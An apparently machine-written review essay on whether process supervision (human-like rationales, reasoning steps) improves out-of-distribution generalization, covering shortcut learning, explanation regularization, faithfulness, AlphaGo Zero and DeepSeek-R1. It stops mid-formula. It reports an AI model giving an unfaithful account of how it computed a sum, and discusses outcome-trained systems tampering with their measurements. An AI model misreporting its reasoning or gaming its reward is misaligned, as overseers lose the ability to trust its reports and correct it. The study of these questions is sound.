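# Does training AI models to process information as humans do improve generalization?

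## What it means to supervise how a model solves a task

Process supervision trains an AI model on how it reaches an answer as well as on whether the answer is right. Outcome supervision, which is more common, scores only the final answer. It penalizes an image classifier for labeling a cow as a camel, regardless of which part of the photo led to the mistake. Process supervision can also penalize an image model for relying on regions that people ignored, or a text classifier for relying on words that no annotator marked as evidence. It can also train a language model to write out the steps a person would write.

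Much of this work trains models to solve tasks the way people do, in the hope that they will generalize better, meaning they will perform well on data that was not in their training set. Researchers disagree on whether this helps. Some expect human guidance to teach models features that remain useful when conditions change. Critics say that it limits capable models, or that it changes only how a model looks from the outside.

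### Why right answers may not be enough

Many rules can produce the same right answers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. This network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

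Location was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Ordinary tests don't reveal shortcuts because they use in-distribution data, which are drawn in the same way as the training data. Revealing them requires out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ from the training data in some stated way.

Large models trained on huge collections of images still took shortcuts in 2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 of these shortcuts from everyday photos, such as an umbrella that makes a model more likely to answer "rainy" when the sun is shining. All fifteen vision-language models tested scored below random guessing on the original photos, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the researchers picked the photos from the mistakes of one model, GPT-4o. On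 newly generated images with the same misleading features, the best model scored 51%, about ten points above chance.

### Outcome signals and process signals

For language models, the distinction is whether training supervises the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its answer (also called a chain of thought). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on grade-school problems. Outcome supervision checked the final number. Process supervision took two forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to reproduce full solutions written by people. In the other form, annotators looked for the first serious mistake in the model's own solutions, which gave a label for every step.

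The same distinction exists in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model trains on its own attempts and earns reward for the better ones. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as a reward at each step and outcome supervision as a single total reward for the whole attempt.

Real systems often mix process and outcome supervision. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organization that favored process supervision, gives the example of a search engine. Its designers could break "is this result trustworthy?" into smaller questions that a person would ask, train a component on each, and then fit a few remaining weights to user ratings.

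Answer-only training can also improve the steps as a side effect. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a condition for this in terms of H(D | Y, R), the uncertainty that remains about whether the outcome is correct (D) once we know which steps are right or wrong (Y) and the model's internal state before it starts to write (R). In mathematics this uncertainty is usually small because valid steps nearly guarantee a valid answer, so a trace that carries information about the outcome must also carry information about the steps. When steps are only loosely related to success, the uncertainty is large and the argument fails. If that is right, explicit process supervision should help most on these tasks.

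### Where a process signal can attach

One place to supervise how a model solves a task is its attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input influenced the output. Researchers compute them from gradients (how much the output would shift if that part changed slightly), from attention weights (how heavily the network draws on that part), or by deleting the part and measuring how the output changes. The human counterpart is a rationale, which can be the words or regions a person marks as evidence for an answer, or a written explanation of the answer. For images, eye-tracking records and click maps can serve the same purpose. Explanation regularization adds a loss term that penalizes differences between a model's attributions and a human rationale. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) found in *ER-TEST* that it made little difference on in-distribution data and more on out-of-distribution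 data.

A training signal can also apply to a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. For example, people might judge which of three objects is the odd one out, and training then makes the representations of objects that people find alike more similar. This shapes what the model treats as similar, without specifying which part of a picture matters.

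Written reasoning steps are the most direct target for supervision because people can read them. Developers can train a model to imitate example steps, or they can train it on scores for the steps it writes. These scores often come from a process reward model, a second model trained to score each step.

### The combined loss

Most of these methods fit one formula:

total loss = task loss + λ × process loss

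The task loss measures how wrong the answers are, the process loss measures how far the supervised part of the processing departs from its standard, and λ sets the weight of the process loss. Setting λ = 0 gives pure outcome supervision. In the version that Joshi and colleagues use, the human rationale labels each word 1 or 0, the attribution gives each word a score between 0 and 1, and the process loss can be the average squared difference between the labels and the scores. A looser variant, which tolerates sloppy annotation better, requires only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one. With written steps, the process loss can penalize the model for giving low probability to the example steps.

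A hypothetical example shows what λ does. Suppose a network must label photos as cow or camel, and in training 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A background rule (grass means cow, sand means camel) mislabels 5% of the photos. A shape rule, which uses the animal's outline, mislabels 8% because some animals are half hidden. Let the task loss be the error rate and the process loss be the share of the attribution that falls on the background, which is 1 for the background rule and 0 for the shape rule.

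| Rule | Total loss at λ = 0 | at λ = 0.02 | at λ = 0.10 | Error with backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 95% |
| Shape | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 8% |

Training on answers alone picks the background rule, because 0.05 is less than 0.08. With the penalty, the background rule has a loss of 0.05 + λ, so training picks the shape rule once λ exceeds 0.03. If the backgrounds are then swapped, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the background rule is wrong 95% of the time, while the shape rule is still wrong only 8% of the time. An in-distribution test would have shown only that the penalty made the classifier three points worse.

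*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation with the same structure. A shape feature determined the label, and a color feature agreed with it 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. A model trained on answers alone approached 99% accuracy in training and fell to 14% in the test, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. But the experimenter gave that predictor the right feature, whereas a process signal depends on people to mark it. If they mark the wrong thing, the signal will push training away from a rule that works.

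### Correct, human-like, or actually used

The claim that a model "reasons properly" may mean that its steps are correct, that they are human-like, or that the model actually uses them to reach its answer. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

Correctness is whether the steps are valid. Uesato and colleagues measured failures of correctness as the share of correctly answered problems in which the trace contained at least one wrong step. Human-likeness is how closely a measured part of the model's processing matches the same measurement on people. A step can be human-like but wrong, as when a pupil adding 36 and 59 forgets to carry and writes 85, and a valid proof can look like nothing a mathematician would write. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged whether each step of a mathematical solution was correct and reasonable,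 but were not asked whether a person would have taken it. SFT on human-written solutions mixes the two properties because those solutions are generally also correct, so if such training improves a model, we can't tell which property helped.

Whether the model uses the steps is harder to establish. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), includes the sum 36 + 59. One internal path estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. That method is correct and is one people use, but it does not match the computation the researchers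 found. Their tracing captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so it cannot strictly rule out a hidden carrying step.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which experiments usually measure as agreement with a human explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the output. The account of carrying the 1 is plausible but unfaithful. A report of the two parallel paths would be more faithful, but most readers would find it odd.

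Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would not need the explanation if they already knew how the model worked. Researchers instead delete the parts of the input that an attribution ranks highest and check whether the model's confidence drops, or keep only those parts and check whether its confidence holds. These tests rest on different assumptions, so an explanation can only be called faithful by the standard of a particular test. The tests' conclusions can also vary across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject.

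Training with an explanation-matching loss directly raises plausibility but may not change faithfulness. This can produce surface mimicry, where the supervised measurement becomes human-like but the features or computation behind the answer do not. In the cow example, the network would shift its attribution onto the animal but still use the grass to reach its answer.

*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) examined how the faithfulness and human-likeness of attributions relate to accuracy in models that answer questions about images. Among highly faithful attributions, the most human-like accompanied correct answers about 90% of the time, and the least human-like about 12.5%. Among unfaithful attributions, human-likeness had essentially no relationship with accuracy. This is a correlation, but it is a good reason not to trust an attention map just because it looks human. In one set of experiments,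 the model with the best OOD accuracy matched human maps less closely than the model trained without human guidance.

### Reading an out-of-distribution result

"Out-of-distribution" covers several kinds of test, which put different demands on a model:

- A new dataset for the same task. Lightman and colleagues, for instance, used physics, chemistry and mathematics exams published after the compilation of their model's training text.
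- Changed answer frequencies. The VQA-CP benchmark, which consists of questions about images, re-divides an older dataset so that the usual answers to a type of question differ between training and test.
- Minimally edited inputs. An editor turns "big dog" into "small dog", and the model gets credit only if it handles both versions. The swapped backgrounds above are a test of this kind.
- Harder or longer problems, as when a model trained on grade-school arithmetic faces pre-algebra.

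Tests that change how often each answer appears are the easiest of these to game. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) showed that answer frequencies in VQA-CP's test set are roughly the inverse of those in its training set, so a method can score higher by avoiding answers that were common in training. Some very simple baselines, including one that answered at random, beat the best published methods on some question types.

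Even on a sound test, an OOD gain means little without the in-distribution score beside it. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated thousands of image models and found that on many datasets OOD accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy along a nearly exact line. A method that lifts both may just be producing a better model overall. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) gives a measure that corrects for this, effective robustness:

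ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

Here acc_in and acc_out are model f's accuracies on the two test sets, and β is the OOD accuracy that other models with the same in-distribution accuracy typically reach. If models with 80% in-distribution accuracy usually score 65% on the OOD test, one that scores 70% has an effective robustness of five points. Some test sets don't show this trend. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital, so a single model's two scores show little about its effective robustness in that case.

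The in-distribution score also shows how much ordinary accuracy was lost when out-of-distribution accuracy improved. Both scores should come from the same trained model. Teney and colleagues found that almost all work on VQA-CP instead retrained the model on a more balanced dataset before measuring ordinary accuracy.

The other safeguard is a random-guidance control, which repeats the training run with the human signal replaced by a random, shuffled or inverted one. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, applied it to a method that trains a model to rank image regions by importance as people do. Human maps raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 48.2%. Random maps raised it to 48.1%, and inverted maps, which highlighted the regions people had considered unimportant, raised it to 48.0%. On a dataset whose answer frequencies did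 not change between training and testing, human maps lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The researchers concluded that the extra loss had worked by keeping the model from learning the training set's usual answers, and that any map could do this. By contrast, when Ying and colleagues replaced the human maps in their own method with random ones, the OOD gain disappeared.

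## The view that human guidance teaches features that keep working

Labels tell a model which answers are right, and people can often also tell it why. The case for human guidance rests on four premises:

1. Training data leave many rules equally good, and only some of them work elsewhere.
2. A training signal about features can remove wrong rules that labels cannot remove.
3. People know which features cause the answer and which merely accompany it.
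4. A rule built on causal features keeps working when conditions change.

If all four premises hold, guided models should do better on out-of-distribution data even when their in-distribution accuracy is no higher. The premise about what people know matters most, because guiding a model toward a wrong feature does harm.

### Training data leave the choice of rule open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on in-distribution data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation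 of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photos it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

The same thing happened with a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions with different random starting points for fine-tuning varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

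D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the shortcut improves in-distribution accuracy. Their example of such a shortcut is surgical ink around skin lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The ink reflects the doctor's judgment, which may rest on information missing from the photo, so a model that ignores it loses accuracy in training. The cow and camel example was also such a case, since the shape rule lowered accuracy by three points. Under pure underspecification, there is a sound rule as accurate as the shortcut, so guiding a model toward it need not reduce accuracy.

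More data of the same kind may not show which feature is stable. Alavi (2026) points out in *Peel, Don't Whack* that two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which feature is stable. Choosing between them requires information beyond the labels. That information could be human knowledge, but it could also be data from several hospitals or cameras, so this premise alone does not justify human guidance.

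### Removing rules that labels cannot remove

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested a form of explanation regularization. An annotator marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and training penalizes the model for reacting to them:

loss = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The part before λ₁ is the task loss, where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k, and ŷ_nk is the model's predicted probability for that class. In the λ₁ term, A_nd is 1 if the annotator marked pixel d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the pixel's gradient attribution, so this term raises the loss only when the model is sensitive to marked pixels. The λ₂ term is a routine penalty on large weights θ.

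Their main test used handwritten digits with a small gray square added in a random corner. In training, the square's shade was 255 − 25 × the digit, so every 3 came with shade 180. In the test set, the shades were random. A network trained on labels alone reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% in the test, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

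A second experiment used tiny color images that two rules could classify perfectly. One rule was that the four corner pixels matched, and the other was that three pixels in the top row all differed. Networks trained on labels alone learned the corner rule every time. Penalizing reliance on the corners made them switch to the other rule, and 50 annotated images (0.2% of the dataset) were enough if every training batch included some of them.

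These experiments show that the mechanism works under ideal conditions. The networks were small, and the researchers marked squares that they had added themselves.

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, found a similar effect with language. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to pick the odd one out from a group of objects. In training, the correct object was unique in color, shape and texture at once, so the agents could not tell from the reward which property mattered. In the test, one object was unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture. During training, some agents also learned to predict short explanations that mentioned only one of the three properties. These agents did not need explanations in the test.

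Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by color, the easiest property to learn. More than 85% of the time, agents trained with explanations chose by whichever property the explanations had named. In related odd-one-out tasks, explanations drawn at random from other situations did not help, so the content of the explanations mattered.

This is strong evidence that a signal about features can determine how a model generalizes. But a program generated the explanations, and nothing in the task made one property more correct than another. An agent given texture explanations would have chosen by texture even if the designers had cared about shape.

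### Penalizing wrong reasons or supplying right ones

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object that penalizing a model for wrong reasons does not teach it the right ones. There may be too many wrong reasons to list, and a model that stops using one can start using another. They also argue that the label loss and the explanation loss can pull the weights in opposite directions, so that the trained model is a poor compromise between the two.

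Their alternative is to mark a region that is sufficient to determine the label, and to train in two alternating stages. The first is ordinary training on labels. In the second, the network processes the image with everything outside the marked region blanked out, and training adjusts only an added layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of the marked region. This restriction keeps the two losses from conflicting in the same update.

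They tested whether models had learned the intended rule by changing the images while keeping the rule the same. For example, models learned to tell drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round heads. The models then had to classify the heads without bodies. The table gives average accuracy over 30 models.

| Training set | Test set | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-stage method |
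|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 foxes and cats, balanced | Heads only | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats, 9:1 imbalance | Heads only | 83.4% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| 50 triangles pointing up or down, balanced | Pentagons cut from triangles | 71.3% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

The gradient penalty, which follows Ross and colleagues, sometimes did worse than training on labels alone. The two-stage method usually did best, although its advantage disappeared on the larger, imbalanced dataset. It also made models more consistent, as one would expect if the explanations settled a choice that the labels left open. When it was used to train ten models on the same 50 fox and cat drawings, pairs of them agreed on 92.7% of test images, compared with 56.0% for models trained on labels alone.

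One reply is that marking everything irrelevant also identifies what is relevant. Ross and colleagues penalized a network's sensitivity to every pixel in their color images except the corners, and it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 when trained on labels alone. They didn't simply train the network to be highly sensitive to the relevant pixels, because a confident model's output should barely change when even a relevant pixel changes slightly, and nobody knows in advance how sensitive it should be.

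The reply works only when the marks are complete. In the same experiment, penalizing just the corners lowered accuracy on small training sets, possibly because the remaining rule was harder to learn.

A larger retest favors changing the training data over penalizing the model's attributions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photo backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a colored patch in the corner, a type of background matched to the garment, or a tint over the whole image. In the test set, they assigned the shortcuts at random. Losses that pushed attributions onto the garment raised average test accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while training on extra images that showed only the garment raised it by up to 4.8 points.

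Even these gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each λ by its accuracy on the shifted test set. They are also much smaller than the recovery on the decoy digits, partly because the benchmark includes weak shortcuts that leave little to correct. The garment-only images helped most with patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, which masking removes completely, and less with the tint, which also covers the garment.

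That suggests masks can't capture every shortcut. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) notes that removal, reweighting and gradient penalties all require the shortcut to be an explicit input to the model. A person can mark a gray square, but not a property of the whole recording or image, because no particular set of pixels contains it.

### Whether people know the right features

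People sometimes clearly know which features will keep working. Ross and colleagues describe a model, trained on the hospital records of pneumonia patients, that learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received better care. A doctor could spot that mistake immediately, while testing the model on similar records would not have revealed it.

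In other cases, experts do not know the right reason or cannot easily express it as a mask. For these, Ross and colleagues suggest asking experts only to recognize a good rule, which is easier than specifying one. They train a model, then train another while penalizing it for relying on the features the first model used most, and repeat. An expert then inspects the models and picks the most sensible. On the decoy digits, one round was enough to recover ordinary accuracy without any human marks.

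A subtler problem arises when experts can name only some of the features that determine an answer, and a shortcut is correlated with the ones they missed. The shortcut then carries useful information that the named features can't supply. In experiments on synthetic data, *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that penalties removed shortcuts correlated only with known features. Most penalties failed when the shortcut was correlated with unknown features, and one common penalty moved all the weight onto the shortcut.

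People may also know only some of the shortcuts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit unknown ones. Alavi works out when this happens in a simplified linear model, where training removes some shortcuts (for instance, by replacing backgrounds) and leaves others. Each feature has a fixed weight, and the model answers correctly when the features favoring the right answer outweigh those against it.

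In the cows and camels example, suppose the animal's shape has weight 1, the ground has weight 1.5, and a fence, which usually appears with cows, has weight 1. A cow on sand beside a fence gets 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the model is right. If training teaches the model to ignore fences, the total falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the model gets this cow wrong, because the fence, though a bad cue, had been offsetting a worse one, the ground.

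Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst-affected group never falls as training covers more shortcuts, although accuracy on other groups can. In the example, the total for the worst case, a cow on sand with no fence, rises from −1.5 to −0.5, so the model still misclassifies it. If training also removes the influence of the ground, only shape is left and the model classifies every cow correctly. Partial guidance therefore makes sense if the goal is to protect the worst case, but it can make a model less accurate on the cases its users meet.

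Mistakes matter more when coverage is partial. In Alavi's model, a mistake is an edit that changes the animal but keeps the old label. Training can tolerate a share of such edits up to

δ* = (p − σ(R_U)) / (2p − 1)

where p is how often the true feature agrees with the label. With a single uncovered shortcut, σ(R_U) is how often that shortcut agrees with the label, and with none it is 0.5. If p is 95% and one remaining shortcut agrees 90% of the time, training tolerates about 5.6% bad edits. With no shortcut remaining, it tolerates up to 50%.

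The worst case is a training set in which the uncovered shortcut always predicts the correct label. In a simulation of this case, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero. Regularization restored some tolerance for bad edits, so the result is more useful as a reason to avoid fitting every annotation exactly than as a prediction about real datasets.

These results concern edited images, and in Alavi's study automatic tools proposed and checked the edits. Human masks can fail in similar ways, for example by omitting the animal's head. A mask records someone's judgment about what matters, but eye tracking records only where someone looked, so using gaze data requires the further assumption that people look at what matters.

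People also understand some tasks poorly. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of predicting protein structures, where deep learning has done well. They suggest that some such domains may be irreducibly complex, so forcing a system to follow simple explanations could do harm. The premise is therefore strongest for everyday objects and known flaws in a dataset, and weakest where a model might find something people have missed.

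### Whether the surviving rule transfers

The argument for transfer comes from the theory of causation. According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), causal knowledge is essentially knowledge about mechanisms that stay the same when conditions change. Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z, and in a new place only the effect of X on Y is different. Someone who knows this structure can relearn that link and keep the rest. With only a table of correlations, they couldn't tell which ones were still valid.

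The causal rule may still not be the most accurate one. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) points out that models restricted to stable features can be too conservative, and can do worse in the new setting than the best model that uses all the features. If most cows in a new country still stand on grass, a classifier that ignores grass loses useful evidence. Guidance helps most when the correlation breaks or reverses, and the stronger tests in this literature are designed to make that happen. In the clothing experiments, several objectives that improved accuracy under the shift also lowered it on data that still contained the shortcut.

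### From features to intermediate steps

The same case can be made for supervising steps. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained agents to imitate a demonstrator's thoughts as well as its actions. The agents moved through a simulated grid of nine rooms on missions such as finding one object and putting it next to another. At each moment the agent wrote a short thought and then chose an action based on it. The loss was

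loss = Σ_t [−α log P(thought_t) − log P(action_t | thought_t)]

where both probabilities also depend on the mission and on what the agent has observed, and α, the weight on thoughts, was 2.

The thoughts were synthetic, although the paper's subtitle refers to imitating human thinking. A hand-coded solver completed the missions, and a program translated its internal states into phrases such as "open red door to explore".

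Agents trained this way learned faster than agents that imitated only actions, and their advantage grew as the missions moved further from training. The average training mission took about 84 steps, and the hardest tests took more than 425. When the researchers supplied the solver's thoughts during the test, the agents were nearly perfect even on the hardest missions, which shows that they could carry out a good plan but had trouble coming up with one.

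To check that the gain did not come from a larger network, the researchers also trained almost the same architecture without the loss on thoughts. This version did clearly worse on ordinary test missions, but on harder missions they compared the full agent only with the smaller one that imitated actions. The experiment supports training agents on competent plans. It gives no evidence that human plans are better than others, because a program generated the plans.

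Demonstrating only good steps is risky. During development, agents trained on the solver's perfect thoughts got stuck switching between wrong plans in the test, because they had never practiced recovering from one. Gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training fixed this.

There is also a mathematical reason to supervise steps. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) studied parity, the problem of determining whether a hidden half of the bits in a string contains an odd or even number of ones. For example, if the hidden positions in the string 10110010 are 2, 3, 5 and 7, the bits there are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is even.

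Answers alone don't indicate which of the roughly 601 million possible sets of 16 positions in a 32-bit string are close to the correct set. On random strings, a guess that has all but one of the hidden positions correct still agrees with the true answer exactly half the time, the same as a coin flip.

Intermediate labels remove this obstacle. In the example, they would give the parity of positions 2 and 3 (odd), then of positions 5 and 7 (odd), and then of all four (even). Each label depends on only two earlier values, and a 32-bit string has just 496 pairs of positions.

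Wies and colleagues proved that with these intermediate labels, a simple recurrent network can learn parity in a number of training updates that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. Without them, its error stays near 50% unless the number of updates grows exponentially. This second result applies to full gradient descent, and other work has avoided it with specially chosen starting weights. In an experiment, a Transformer the size of BERT-base, a well-known language model, was trained only on the answers and had learned nothing about 32-bit parity after more than two million steps. It learned the task easily when trained with intermediate labels.

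They showed that, with enough intermediate labels, the positive result extends to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible to learn efficiently without such labels.

The result shows that breaking a task into steps can make it learnable, but the steps do not have to resemble human reasoning. In the general proof, they are the outputs of logic gates in a circuit. Whoever supplies the labels must know the circuit, just as the parity teacher must know the hidden positions. The theorem concerns new strings drawn in the same way as the training strings, so it is about learning rather than OOD transfer. It also leaves open how many labels steps save on ordinary reasoning tasks.

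### When nobody can check the outcome

Ought's case for process supervision starts with tasks whose outcomes come too late to use for training. It can take decades to find out whether a policy worked or a line of research was worthwhile. Ought proposed breaking such tasks into short steps that people can demonstrate and judge. To advise someone on iron supplements, for example, a system might find the relevant trials, assess the quality of each, and check whether the participants resembled that person. Users would trust the advice because each step was sound, even without a record of results on similar questions.

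The argument is also about safety. Any outcome measure is a proxy for what people want, and a capable system trained to score well on it has an incentive to raise the score in unintended ways, such as tampering with the measurement. If each component is instead trained on how well it performs a limited role that people understand, it has less incentive to manipulate the final result.

Ought acknowledged that end-to-end training poses a serious difficulty. It can almost always improve any single metric, so developers who compete on that metric will want to use it, but it gradually changes the components until their original descriptions no longer fit. Someone also has to find a good way to break down the task, which again raises the question of what people know.

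This argument requires steps that people can check and that the system actually uses. A step that no person would have thought of is acceptable if a person can verify it. Human-likeness helps only insofar as it makes checking easier.

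## The view that human procedures hold capable models back

People solve problems under limits that computers do not share. A person can keep only a few items in mind at once and sees sharply only in a small area around the point of gaze. Many human procedures are ways of coping with these limits. People learn to add column by column because few can hold a long sum in their heads, and they move their eyes around a picture to see its details. A neural network that receives every pixel at once does not need to look from place to place.

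Critics of human guidance conclude that a model whose limits differ from a human's should find its own method. They accept that a human procedure can help at first, because it works better than anything an untrained model would find quickly. But they argue that continuing to reward the procedure during training can stop the model from finding a better one.

The combined loss can make training keep the human method even when another method is more accurate. Suppose the human method for some task gets 10% of answers wrong and another method gets 5% wrong, and the process loss is 0 for the human method and 1 for the other. The total loss is then 0.10 for the human method and 0.05 + λ for the other, so training keeps the human method whenever λ exceeds 0.05. The same penalty removed a shortcut in the cow and camel example. In both cases, a rule that differs from the human one has a lower error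 on the training data, so only a test under new conditions can show whether that rule is a shortcut or an improvement.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues that general methods that exploit computing power eventually far outperform methods built on human knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more of it becomes available for search and learning to use.

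The essay's evidence is a series of historical cases. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but researchers later replaced these methods with deep networks. In each case, according to Sutton, built-in knowledge helped in the short term but later stopped producing gains and hindered further progress.

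Sutton grants that using human knowledge need not conflict with using more computation, but he argues that in practice it does. Time spent on one is taken from the other, and knowledge-based designs tend to be complicated in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

This argument applies only partly to process supervision. Most of Sutton's examples concern knowledge that researchers wrote into a program by hand, whereas a model trained with a loss term has to learn how to satisfy it, and developers can reduce the term's weight, λ, later in training. The essay also covers only how well systems perform, not whether they generalize to new conditions. Its most relevant point is a warning against building in "how we think we think". People may be wrong about how they solve problems, so the procedure they write down may not be the one they use.

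### Go without human games

DeepMind ran a controlled experiment on one of Sutton's examples, the board game Go. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random play and was trained without human games.

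AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a prediction v of who will win. Before each move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network. This search produced a better set of move probabilities, π. At the end of the game the program recorded the winner, z, as +1 or −1. Training then minimized

loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c Σ_i θ_i²

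The first part penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalizes the network for giving low probability to the moves a that the search favored, and the third again penalizes large weights θ. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the stronger search supplied better targets.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. That score exaggerates the benefit of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate test, two changes to the design each added about 600 Elo points (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games).

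To isolate the effect of human data, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games. It played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. They then tested the networks on professional games:

| Measure | Human-trained | Self-taught, 3 days | Self-taught, larger network, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
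| Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network modeled human play better but played less well. It was also worse at predicting who would win, although the researchers had given that part of its training little weight.

The self-taught program's play overlapped with human play. It chose the professional's move about half the time, and it rediscovered several standard corner sequences before settling on variations that nobody had known. But it learned in a different order from people. It learned ladders, a type of capturing sequence that human beginners learn early, much later in its training.

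These results show that self-play beats imitation alone. They leave open whether starting with human games does lasting harm, because the human-trained network never went on to self-play. That network had also learned from amateur games, so training on games by stronger players might have raised the level it could reach.

The program AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing the effect of starting from human games. It shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm but first learned to imitate human games. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. But Master also relied on handcrafted input features, so the human games may not explain its loss.

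The experiment is also not evidence against supervising individual steps, because AlphaGo Zero's search supplied a training target for every move, which is much more detailed than a win or a loss. Those targets came from a stronger version of its own play, whereas the human-trained network had learned to copy people's moves.

### Language models trained only on answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar experiment with language models in *DeepSeek-R1*, and *Nature* published a version that September. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) suspected that human examples would limit the strategies a model tried. They pointed out that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that a hard problem requires, so a model that imitates such solutions may not learn to check its work.

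They therefore trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning, without any SFT, to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model trained on web pages and e-books. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. A program verified each answer against a reference answer or by running test cases. The reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained.

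For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared each attempt's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

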